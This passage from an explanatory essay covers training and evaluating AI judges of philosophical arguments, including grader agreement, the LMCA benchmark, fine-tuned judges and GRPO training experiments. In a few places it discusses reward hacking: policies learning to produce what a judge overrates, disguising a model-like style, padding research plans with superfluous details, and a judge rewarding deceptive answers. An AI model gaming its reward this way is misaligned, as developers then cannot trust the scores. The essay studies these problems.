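An examiner who is consistently generous does no harm under GRPO, but the third pattern would do serious harm, because training on one examiner's marks would produce essays that the other marks lower. White suspects that such examiners were looking for different qualities. Examiners were supposed to resolve disagreements by discussion, but in most cases the "agreed" mark was just the average of the original two. LMCA's raters changed their minds more, but they also had much more time per text.

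Disagreement was less systematic in a French experiment outside philosophy. For *La loterie des notes au bac*, Suchaut (2008) had 66 teachers each mark three of six economics and social science scripts from the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam. The highest and lowest marks for the same script were 9 to 11 points apart on a 20-point scale. Teachers who were harsh on one script weren't reliably harsh on the others, so adjusting for each teacher's generosity wouldn't have helped. Differences between the scripts accounted for only 37% of the variation in marks in one region and 53% in the other.

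### The ceiling on a judge's score

Even a perfect judge can't match noisy ratings perfectly. Suppose two graders' ratings of an essay are its quality $Q$ plus separate errors, $R_1 = Q + e_1$ and $R_2 = Q + e_2$. If the errors are independent of quality and of each other, and vary equally, the correlation between the graders is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

A perfect judge reports $Q$ itself. Its correlation with the first grader is

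$$\frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(Q)}\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(e)}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

If two graders correlate at 0.64, a perfect judge correlates with either of them at 0.8. A judge could score higher only by reproducing that grader's errors. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a version of this limit for datasets where items have different numbers of ratings and different amounts of noise. It tests the formula by splitting the ratings in four datasets of speech, films and music. When the film raters were split into two groups, the groups' averages correlated at 0.728, close to the 0.734 the formula predicted.

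Averaging $k$ graders leaves quality alone and divides the variance of the error by $k$. The correlation between two such averages is given by the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

A perfect judge then correlates with the average of $k$ graders at $\sqrt{\rho_k}$. *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), by England's exam regulator Ofqual, cites a 1949 study by Wiseman, who combined four examiners' marks for school essays and claimed a reliability of up to 0.946. By the formula for $\rho_k$, this would require single examiners to correlate with each other at 0.81. Later researchers questioned Wiseman's claim.

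The ceiling also depends on how much the essays differ in quality. The eight ordinary marks for the Descartes essay have a standard deviation of 4. If that is typical, the variance of a marker's error is 16. In a mixed class where quality has a standard deviation of 6 marks, $\rho$ is 36/52, or 0.69, and the ceiling is 0.83. Eight essays by one policy on one prompt would probably be more alike. If the standard deviation of their quality is 3, $\rho$ falls to 9/25, or 0.36, and the ceiling falls to 0.6, even with equally careful markers. LMCA mixes many very weak objections with some excellent ones, which makes high correlations easier to reach. Its raters also found ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 harder to determine precisely than ratings near the ends of the scale, and a competent policy's essays might often fall in that middle range.

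LMCA's published score is 100 times the correlation between a judge's overall ratings and the experts' average. Cooper and colleagues estimate from inter-rater agreement that a judge with the best possible ratings would score about 85. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, links the estimate to the roughly 50 objections that four to six people rated. Neither group shows the calculation. The 2025 paper gave its ceiling as a distance of 0.126 from Cooper's first ratings, which can't be converted into a correlation.

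If 0.85 is $\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two raters, then $\rho$ is about 0.72. If 0.85 is instead $\rho$ itself, a perfect judge could reach $\sqrt{0.85}$, or 0.92. The first reading fits the claim about maximally good ratings better, but the figure is still approximate. With 52 objections and one pair of raters, a measured correlation of 0.72 would have a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.83, which puts the ceiling for a perfect judge between 0.75 and 0.91. Having more raters narrows that range, but drawing the objections from only 19 positions widens it.

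### Choosing the best of eight essays

Suppose a policy writes eight essays and a judge picks the highest-scoring one. If quality is normally distributed, the best of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge's scores are also normal and correlate with quality at $r$, the essay it picks is on average only $r$ times as far above the mean, because the highest-scoring essay is often not the best one. That is 1.21 standard deviations at $r = 0.85$ and 0.85 standard deviations at $r = 0.6$.

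The next table applies this to human graders whose errors are independent. The first case uses a correlation of 0.72 between graders, which is the correlation in LMCA if the ceiling is right. The second uses 0.36, as in the example of eight similar essays.

| Graders averaged | Gain if two graders correlate at 0.72 | Gain if they correlate at 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
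| 4 | 1.36 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 1.38 | 1.25 |

A second grader adds little when graders agree well, but when agreement is poor, using four graders improves the selection of essays almost as much as using one reliable grader. Even the worst case in the table is far better than choosing essays at random, so noisy ratings can still be useful for selection.

Noise in the ratings makes a judge's score on LMCA lower than its correlation with quality. If the errors are independent and the ceiling is 0.85, a judge that correlates with the ratings at 0.6 correlates with quality at 0.6/0.85, or 0.71, and gains 1.00.

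### When graders share a bias

Shared bias has the opposite effect and makes both graders and judges look better than they are. Suppose quality and each grader's error both have a variance of 1. In one group of graders, the errors are independent. In another, half of the error variance comes from a shared preference that is unrelated to quality, such as a preference for a particular style.

| | Independent errors | Half of the error shared |
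|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two graders | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| One grader's correlation with quality | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average of four graders' correlation with quality | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Limit as graders are added | 1 | 0.82 |

The graders are equally good individually, but the group with a shared bias agrees more and so seems more reliable. Averaging more graders' ratings removes only the independent part of their error. Cumlin's formula can't reveal the shared bias either, because his perfect predictor predicts the expected rating, which includes that bias. Training also mostly cancels out independent errors but not a shared preference.

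White's objection to averaging is that if one examiner rewards originality and another rewards careful exegesis, their marks may not converge on any single quality. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that such a quality exists. That assumption seems reasonable for LMCA's raters, because discussion brought most of their ratings together, but they had also agreed on a rubric that defines quality largely as refuting the position.

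LMCA's raters could easily share biases. By August 2026, its four main raters all worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and decision theory and AI safety are among the dataset's main subjects. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. One possible bias is against objections that read as model-written. Models wrote about half of the objections in the 2025 version, and the raters could often tell where a text came from, although they weren't shown its source. Model-written objections are disproportionately weak, so some suspicion was justified. But if all the raters scored a good argument slightly too low because it sounded like a model, the test would count that as agreement.

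Cooper's role adds a different risk, since many of her ratings can't be checked against another grader's. The 2026 release has 2,140 ratings for 1,461 objections, so at least 782 objections, more than half, have only one rating, which is almost always hers. Exam boards in England often use single markers too, and Walland and Benton (2026) note in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* that critics question the method's reliability. But one person can apply the same standard throughout and cover many more texts. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* describes the same choice between many items with few raters and few items with many.

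Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest model judges. That catches slips only where a model disagreed with her, so it would miss a kind of objection that she and the models both undervalue. Having philosophers from outside the group rate the 52 test objections would be more informative. If their ratings correlated with the original raters' about as well as the original raters' ratings correlate with each other, a bias peculiar to the group would be less likely.

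Such a bias matters more once someone trains a judge on the ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes fine-tuning an open model on LMCA's expert ratings, as a step towards a reward model. If Cooper tends to underrate objections to a position's framing, the judge will probably learn to underrate them too, and a policy trained on that judge will learn to avoid writing them. Testing the judge on held-out objections wouldn't expose the problem if Cooper rated those too.

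## Can judge models recognise a good philosophical argument?

LMCA's raters agreed closely about the two objections to the Aunt Dahlia argument, but Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, badly misjudged one of them. The argument tries to derive an "ought" from an "is" by reasoning that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. The good objection is that the second premise is really a moral claim. The bad one is that the first premise already contains an "ought", when it only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes.

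Someone who thinks nobody has any moral duties can accept the first premise, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. The experts rated the bad objection between 0 and 0.05, but Opus 4 rated it 0.9. Its written assessment calls the premise "grammatically descriptive" but still counts the belief's moral content as a hidden moral claim and calls the objection insightful.

Opus 4 matched the experts on four of the seven dimensions, correctly rating the bad objection as central, clear, free of padding and limited to a single issue. But it gave the objection 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, while no expert gave it more than 0.1 for strength or 0.2 for correctness. Cooper and colleagues chose the example because it was one of the model's largest mistakes, but they consider it a fairly typical kind of failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion after little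 reasoning. Putting examples in the prompt made models reason more carefully and prevented some of these failures.

Newer models are considerably better judges, though they still fall short of the estimated limit. A few hundred expert ratings can greatly improve a smaller model. It's less clear how much these judges respond to the reasoning itself rather than to other features that good objections in the dataset happen to share.

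### The 2025 scores

Cooper and colleagues ranked models by how well they ordered objections to the same position. This uses the same penalty for misordered pairs as the test of the raters' agreement, and a tie costs half as much. These were some of the average errors in September 2025, with margins of about 0.02 each way:

| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
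| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.131 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |

Better models have since replaced all of these, but the old scores help interpret the training experiments. The Meta and Yale study used gpt-oss-120b as its reference judge, and GPT-4.1 picked the winners on Arena-Hard. On LMCA, both had only about a quarter less error than random scores. The comparison is rough, because the training experiments weren't about philosophy and the LMCA test used a compressed version of gpt-oss-120b, but neither model would have been a good reference judge for philosophical essays.

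Even GPT-5's ratings were further from those of the main rater, Emery Cooper, than her colleagues' ratings were. On the objections that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, GPT-5's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.208 on the paper's combined measure, compared with 0.139 for Oesterheld's.

Extra thinking before the answer made little difference in 2025. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, but both changes were within the margins of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

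The ranking error can also miss a mistake like Opus 4's. If a judge gives the worthless Aunt Dahlia objection 0.9 and the good one 0.95, the order is right and the error for that pair is zero. But if the training group also contained two mediocre objections, correctly scored 0.4, GRPO would reinforce the worthless objection and penalise the mediocre ones. The ranking error shows this only if the dataset also has mediocre objections to the same position, and in 2025, 163 of the 442 positions had only one rated objection.

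### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other tests into the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

| Test | Weight | What it measures | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | How closely a model's ratings of objections follow the experts' | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Whether a model's probabilities and preferences are consistent | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers to 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory | About 100 |

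The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 ± 2.1.

Only LMCA tests whether a model can judge an argument. ACCoRD tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent. For example, it would detect the error if a model assigned a 30% probability to utilitarianism being true but 40% to utilitarianism being true *and* people having free will. But a perfectly consistent model could still wrongly classify the first premise about Aunt Dahlia as containing a moral claim. DTBench's questions cover situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour or where it interacts with near copies of itself, and Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of the questions correctly.

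The other two tests can add at most 40 points to the index, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA (33.6/0.6). That score means its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.56 with the experts' ratings. Cooper and colleagues say the best LMCA scores are still well below the ceiling.

The index has risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Extrapolating loosely, Cooper and colleagues expect LMCA scores to start levelling off near the ceiling around August 2027. Models released since August 2026 may well have passed Opus 5. General ability doesn't perfectly predict index scores. Fable 5 does better than Anthropic's other models on many outside benchmarks but scored below Opus 5 on the index.

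Epoch AI notes that the LMCA dataset isn't public, which makes it less likely that models learned the ratings from the internet. But Anthropic collaborated on the index that its own model leads, so a test with ratings from an unconnected group would be useful.

Expert ratings of earlier objections can also help a judge rate new ones. To test how well models write objections, Cooper and colleagues give a judge three existing objections to a position, with their expert ratings, and have it rate a new one. They report that the judge's ratings are fairly accurate. The method suits a benchmark better than large-scale training, since experts would first have to rate several objections to every position in the training set.

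### Teaching a judge with expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, examines whether expert ratings can improve a judge as well as test it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The experts had mostly recorded ratings without explanations, and writing exemplary explanations would have taken them far longer. This made it hard to use the obvious training method, which is to show the model good reasoning about each objection.

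The researchers therefore dropped the reasoning and asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9. They read the probability it assigned to each digit. The rating is the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities. If the model gives 7 a probability of 60%, 8 a probability of 30% and 2 a probability of 10%, the rating is 6.8. The same text always gets the same rating, and the model only needs to run once. Different texts also rarely get the same rating, which would be useful in training.

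Before training, skipping the reasoning only slightly increased the Qwen model's ranking errors on a small test. It increased the errors of Opus 4.8, a stronger model the researchers used for comparison, somewhat more. The table gives both models' errors.

| Model | Rating without reasoning | Rating after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.065 | 0.050 |

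Reasoning lowered Qwen's error by 8% and Opus's by 23%, so judging without reasoning may lose more accuracy when the judge is a stronger model. The comparison for Opus is less exact because the researchers couldn't access its probabilities and instead averaged eight ratings on a scale from 0 to 99.

In training, each expert rating became a target distribution over the ten digits. If $\mu$ is the expert's rating on the 0–9 scale, the target probability of digit $k$ follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve centred on $\mu$, and the loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the model's probabilities $p_k$:

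$$q_k \propto e^{-(k-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \log p_k$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. With $\sigma = 1$ and an expert rating of 6, the target assigns 40% probability to the digit 6, 24% each to 5 and 7, and 5% each to 4 and 8. A model that answers 7 is penalised only slightly, which makes sense because the expert might have said 7 on another day.

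A model trained only on the average could match a rating of 4.5 by putting half of its probability on 0 (a worthless objection) and half on 9 (a perfect one). The Gaussian target heavily penalises that split.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate judge on each split, with three passes through the training set. They used LoRA, a common technique that trains only a small set of added weights. All five judges had lower ranking errors than the original model on objections they hadn't seen. They closed about half of the original model's gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both Claude models reasoned at length and gave three ratings, which the researchers averaged.

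Three epochs of training were too few. The researchers trained one judge for twelve epochs on one of the splits, using 262 objections instead of 343 because they set some aside for validation.

| Training | Error in English | Error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Three epochs | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Twelve epochs | 0.053 | 0.055 |

A measure of how well the judge reproduced its training ratings rose from 0.20 after three epochs to 0.98 after twelve. Its error on new objections fell by more than half, even though a fit that close often means a model has memorised its examples and will do worse on new ones. This is an impressive result from 262 examples, though it comes from one split of the data.

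The researchers conclude that models have more ability to judge conceptual arguments than ordinary prompts bring out. That seems likely, because a few hundred ratings without explanations are unlikely to teach a model philosophy. The ratings could teach it which faults these experts take seriously and how low to score a bad objection. They could also teach it the experts' tastes, and a test on the same experts' ratings can't reveal that.

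### Where the improvement came from

Most of the improvement was in spotting bad objections. On one test split, the experts rated 100 objections at 0.1 or below. The untrained model scored nearly all of them too high, especially the model-written ones.

| Worthless objections | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before | Rated 0.9 or more after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
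| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The zeros are somewhat weaker evidence than the ranking error, because a judge that had only become more cautious would also stop giving 0.9 to bad objections. The Gaussian target encourages some caution, since it puts part of the probability on lower digits even when the expert's rating is 9. Lowering every rating equally would leave the order, and so the ranking error, unchanged.

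The difference between 29% and 10% suggests that the untrained model was biased towards the fluent, confident style of model-written prose. The difference could also come from how Cooper and colleagues built the dataset. They had models write many objections and their best judge models rate them all. They then picked from the objections that the judges disagreed on or rated highly, including some that the judges were wrong about.

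A made-up case shows how such a filter could produce the gap even if judges have no preference for model-written prose. In this case, judges overrate one worthless objection in ten, whoever wrote it. Models write 1,000 worthless objections, so the judges overrate 100 of them. If the dataset includes 30 of those 100 and 70 of the other 900, judges will overrate 30% of its worthless model-written objections, but only 10% of the human-written ones, which didn't go through the filter.

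*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes the actual selection as fairly weak, because nobody chose objections specifically to fool Qwen. The filter would affect Qwen's ratings only where Qwen makes the same mistakes as the judges used for filtering. If Qwen often does, the test set contains unusually many objections that it overrates, which leaves more room for improvement than ordinary objections would. But a policy trained against a judge also learns to produce whatever the judge overrates, so training the judge to reject such objections could be especially useful.

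A judge can also improve on LMCA without getting better at assessing arguments, by learning to tell who wrote the objection. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long objections they wrote themselves are almost always strong, while model-written ones are disproportionately weak, and they suspect that a judge could score well by picking up on such patterns. This shortcut would not help train a policy, because one model writes all the essays in a GRPO group. Marking them all down equally for sounding like a model would leave their advantages unchanged. If some essays sounded less like a model than others, the policy would learn to disguise its style.

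### Rewriting and translating the objections

The researchers tested whether the judges depended on style by having them rate rewritten versions of the objections. The trained judges kept their advantage over the original model, and each rewrite got nearly the same rating as the objection it was based on. This is good evidence that the trained judges hadn't just memorised the wording of bad objections.

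But the untrained model's ratings were almost as stable when the wording changed, and it had given 29% of the worthless model-written objections 0.9 or more. Wording alone therefore probably doesn't explain why it overrated them. The cause may be something that rewriting preserves, such as the order of the points or a familiar kind of complaint, or it may be the filter. A trained judge could have learned to mark objections down for such features, which would include making three loosely related points.

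Translation into Mandarin changes more of the surface, and ratings moved more. On two of the five splits, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one. Stopping training too early may partly explain this, since the judge trained for twelve epochs did almost as well in Mandarin as in English. That judge can't be relying on particular English phrases, but it could still be relying on length, structure or the type of point made.

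Tests of this kind check whether a rating stays the same when it should, so a judge that gave every objection 0.5 would pass them. A developer also needs to check that the rating changes when the reasoning does. The Aunt Dahlia objections are a good model for such a test because they share an opening sentence and a target, but one is worthless and the other is nearly perfect. An expert could change the one step that makes a strong objection work and keep its style and structure. If a judge's rating hardly fell, the judge would be responding to something other than the argument.

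### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

Another approach is to ask a judge about the reasoning and the presentation separately. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 open models on a collection of 1,271 short arguments about 20 debate topics. For each pair of arguments, the model chose the better one or declared a tie, on one of three dimensions:

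- **Logic:** whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion.
- **Rhetoric:** whether the argument would persuade its audience, through clarity, credibility, emotional appeal and similar qualities.
- **Dialectic:** whether it helps to resolve the disagreement, for instance by answering counterarguments.

Each model judged all 13,952 pairs three times. Ocampo and colleagues built rankings from the majority verdicts using a Bradley-Terry model, which turns comparisons into strengths. They then compared these rankings with ones built the same way from crowd workers' choices.

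The best judge was Llama-70B with three worked examples in its prompt. The strengths it assigned to arguments correlated with the crowd's at 0.47, compared with 0.10 for a baseline that always chose argument A. Qwen2.5-72B was nearly as good, while some smaller models produced rankings unrelated to the crowd's.

The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for Llama-70B and calls this moderate agreement, which is too generous. Kappa should be 0 for a judge that always gives the same answer, but the paper reports 0.41 to 0.44 for the baseline that always chose A, and 0.29 for random guessing. Llama-70B gave the same verdict as the crowd worker 53% of the time, compared with 46–48% for always choosing A and 36% for guessing. Llama-70B's kappa would probably be below 0.3 if it were calculated in the usual way.

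These results are weaker evidence than LMCA's about how well current models can judge philosophy. The models are several generations old, the arguments come from ordinary debates, and the labels come from crowd workers instead of experts. Only one worker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two workers would have agreed or how high a perfect judge could have scored. The models were at least stable, changing their verdicts on fewer than 7.75% of pairs between runs. Asking the two best models to reason about each dimension's components, without giving examples, raised Llama-70B's correlation with the crowd from 0.442 to 0.465 but lowered Qwen2.5-72B's from 0.463 to 0.435. The instructions allowed them to output only the verdict, so they couldn't write out their reasoning.

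Llama-70B did almost equally well on all three dimensions, with correlations of 0.474 for logic, 0.476 for rhetoric and 0.469 for dialectic. It may be equally good at judging each one, or its three scores for each argument may reflect a single overall impression. The same may be true of the crowd workers' scores.

Comparing the model's ranking for logic with the crowd's ranking for rhetoric would help to settle this. If they matched as closely as the model's and the crowd's rankings for logic do, asking about logic would have made little difference. A rubric with separate criteria for reasoning and style would then count the same impression twice, and giving more weight to reasoning would hardly change which essays the policy learned to write.

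## Has training against a judge made any model argue better?

The best evidence that training against a judge improves a model's arguments comes from research plans. In 70% of comparisons, machine-learning experts preferred the plans a model wrote after training on rubric scores to those it wrote before. But a research plan is only partly an argument, and in the closest experiment on moral arguments, no person graded the results. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training models against such judges as a natural next step and predicts that reward hacking will be a major challenge.

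### What would count as evidence

To find out whether training on a judge's scores for essays about promises has made a model argue better, someone has to compare its new essays with essays it wrote before training. The graders should be independent of the training judge, ideally philosophers who don't know which version of the model wrote which essay. Scores from a second judge model are weaker evidence. In the Meta and Yale experiment, GPT-4.1 gave high marks to deceptive answers even though it had no part in the training.

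The essays also need to be similar in length, because a longer essay can win by covering more material. A word limit helps, but a model that used to write 400-word essays can still start writing 750-word ones under a 750-word limit.

The comparison should also include the untrained model with a better prompt. If asking that model for a tight argument that answers the strongest objection produces equally good essays, the training achieved no more than prompting would have.

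### Rewarding moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind came closest to this test in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They wanted to improve a model's moral judgement by rewarding good arguments.

The 156 dilemmas came from four classic novels. A logic solver checked that the two duties in each dilemma could be fulfilled separately but not together. This was meant to rule out easy compromises, like the tactful but honest review that every answer to the fashion blogger's dilemma recommended. Each dilemma appeared five times, each time with instructions to argue from a different ethical theory.

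The policy, a small Gemma 4 model, wrote eight answers to each prompt. The same model then served as the judge and compared every pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the code recorded a tie. A version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties turned the verdicts into strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu\, e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of answer $i$, and $\nu$ is greater than 1. If $\nu$ is 2, two equally strong answers each have a one-in-three chance of winning, and the remaining third is the chance of a tie. The reward was the strength minus a length penalty:

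$$r_i = s_i - \lambda\,\frac{\text{length}_i - \text{mean length}}{\text{standard deviation of length}}$$

The mean and standard deviation are those of the eight answers in the group. Despite the penalty, the average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words. As De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues explain, a penalty that compares answers only within their group can't stop them all from getting longer together. If all eight answers become 38% longer, each one's penalty stays the same.

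The style changed too, with "must" and "should" becoming much more common and "because" and "though" becoming rarer. Of all the features measured, the judge's scores favoured "must" and "should" most. This is the opposite of the usual worry that judges teach models to hedge.

It's unclear whether the arguments improved, because no person graded the answers and word counts can't show whether the reasoning got better. "Breaking the promise wrongs her because she has relied on it" gives a reason that a critic can examine, but "We must therefore keep it" doesn't, unless the reason appears elsewhere in the answer.

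The researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. When its verdict was the same whichever argument came first, it chose the argument that people had rated higher 78.5% of the time. But it had no stable preference on 33.5% of the pairs, and that share rose to 47.3% after training.

They then tested the policy's moral judgement on other tasks. The last column shows the untrained model with four chosen examples in its prompt.

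| Test | Before training | After training | Untrained, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options are reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

Training made the model more consistent but did not improve its judgement, and the model got slightly worse at the fables. Two variants of the experiment showed the same pattern, but each was run only once. Four examples in a prompt improved consistency more than training did, but they also made the model far more likely to accept a user's framing.

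These results are evidence against the idea that rewarding good arguments will automatically produce good moral judgement. They are weaker evidence about whether training improved the arguments, because choosing a fable's moral from five options takes little argument. A model could learn to argue better and still score the same.

### Research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to write plans for research goals, and asked people to grade the results. One goal was to design a system that automatically improves the documentation of software tools that language models use.

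A language model extracted each goal from a published paper, along with a rubric and a reference plan. A second model then selected the best goals and cut each rubric to ten criteria. During training, a frozen copy of Qwen3-30B graded the plans with the rubric and reference plan in view. A criterion counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and giving a well-justified rationale. The reward was

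$$r = \frac{\text{criteria satisfied}}{\text{all criteria}} - \mathbb{1}[\text{over 750 words or wrongly formatted}]$$

A 751-word plan that met eight of the ten criteria therefore scored −0.2. The policy's reasoning before the plan had no length limit.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair and had 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10 after training.

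| Question | Chose the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which better addresses the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which proposes a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which has less unnecessary complexity? | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that training on a judge's scores can improve writing that no program can check. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, by contrast, judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training. The word limit may partly explain the difference.

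Another reason may be that Goel and colleagues stopped training early. The training judge's scores kept rising throughout, but after about 120 steps a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer rated the plans as improving. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the training judge's scores. The experts evaluated plans from step 100, so their verdict doesn't apply to a model trained for longer.

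The improvement also didn't come from copying good plans. In tests that Claude graded, training a smaller model to imitate the reference plans lowered the share of criteria it met from 12.0% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 29.7%.

The experts agreed more on the overall trend than on individual plans. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the untrained model's for 2. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, we would expect about 34 and 3. The results therefore show little sign that the experts agreed on which goals were the exceptions, although tied scores could also have reduced the number of unanimous verdicts.

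On individual plans, the majority verdict of three leading judge models agreed only modestly with the experts' consensus (Cohen's kappa of 0.297). The reported gains in medicine and other sciences depend on scores from the same three models.

A research plan is somewhat like a philosophy essay. Readers have to judge whether it is sound without seeing any results, and a good plan addresses rival explanations much as a good essay addresses objections. But the rubrics for these plans had a reliable source, because each goal came from a paper that reported an approach that worked. The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. Philosophers probably wouldn't agree that an essay on promises must raise four particular objections. The plans also improved most at meeting stated requirements, which a model can do without getting better at supporting a conclusion.

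### Peer reviews and rebuttals

A peer review is closer in form to a philosophical objection, because it explains what is wrong with someone else's text. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to review machine-learning papers and rate them from 1 to 10. One part of the reward depended on how close the model's rating $\hat{s}$ came to the human reviewers' average $s$:

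$$R_{\text{rating}} = e^{-(s-\hat{s})^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the two ratings move apart. The other main part of the reward was 1 if a judge model preferred the review to a reference review, and 0 otherwise.

Both parts were needed. When the researchers rewarded only accurate ratings, the reviews became generic and lacked analysis. A model can evidently learn to give better verdicts without learning to give good reasons for them. The same problem would arise in training a model on philosophy if a developer rewarded only the right conclusion, even if everyone agreed on what it was.

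Zeng and colleagues report that their model gave more accurate ratings and wrote better reviews than earlier systems. Human ratings provide an independent check on the accuracy claim, but a Llama model judged the reviews. It scored them on seven qualities, including analytical depth and how closely a review captured the critique a plausible human reviewer would make. A high score could therefore mean that Zeng's model had learned to write typical reviews.

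In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoided judge models because different judges and prompts give inconsistent rewards for something as subjective as criticism. They trained one model to review papers and another to write the authors' replies. The reward measured how close the text was in meaning to what human experts had written. It also checked the format and compared the citations with a log of the model's searches to catch invented sources.

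Su and colleagues report deeper reasoning and more accurate citations. Their citation check would also be useful for philosophical essays, since a program can confirm that a cited article exists. But the similarity reward would be low for an excellent objection that no human reviewer raised.

Replying to objections is also a large part of philosophy. But authors write rebuttals partly to get their papers accepted, so a model that learns to imitate rebuttals may learn to defend a paper even when the reviewer is right. In a philosophical essay, the best reply is sometimes to concede the point and change the thesis.

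### Would a model only learn the judge's opinions?

The blog essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* predicts that training could improve a policy's arguments and still pull it towards the judge's existing views.

Even a small bias in the judge could strongly affect training, because GRPO magnifies small differences in scores. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to the scores of essays that say people should always keep their promises. If the policy writes four equally good essays, two on each side, the two favoured essays get advantages of +1 and the other two get −1. Training then makes the policy less likely to defend breaking a promise, even though it argued both sides equally well.

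LMCA offers a partial answer by grading arguments instead of conclusions. Cooper and colleagues note that philosophy textbooks mainly teach arguments, since few of the big debates have been settled.

Under GRPO, grading objections to a given position also keeps the judge's bias about that position out of the advantages. If the prompt supplies the thesis that one may break a promise to help a stranger, all four responses attack that thesis. A judge biased against the thesis gives each response the same bonus, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

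A judge's preference for one kind of objection would remain. A Kantian judge might give less credit to an objection about consequences than to an equally good objection that only the person who received a promise can release the promiser from it. The policy would then learn to raise mostly Kantian objections, whichever thesis it was attacking.

The experiment with dilemmas from novels is consistent with this. Each prompt assigned an ethical theory, so the judge's preference for one theory couldn't favour some answers in a group over others. The policy didn't drift towards any school of ethics, and Kantian vocabulary became less common even in answers to Kantian prompts. The judge's preferred style of arguing became more common under all five theories. Because the judge and the policy were the same model, the experiment couldn't show whether a policy would adopt the opinions of a different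 judge.

Cooper and colleagues also suggest that safety training may make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. A judge with this fault might give every objection to a popular view the lowest score, which would leave the policy with no signal about how to challenge that view.

### Measuring the objections a model writes

LMCA could help test whether training improves a model's arguments, but its usual score wouldn't be enough, because it measures how well a model rates objections. A model can rate objections well without being able to write good ones.

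*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used LMCA to look for side effects of training models to be cautious with their own money and other resources. Each model learned to imitate a copy of itself whose prompt described a cautious character. The training did not reward argument quality.

The researchers tried 12 versions of the description and measured how much the ratings from two of the models differed from an expert's on 747 objections.

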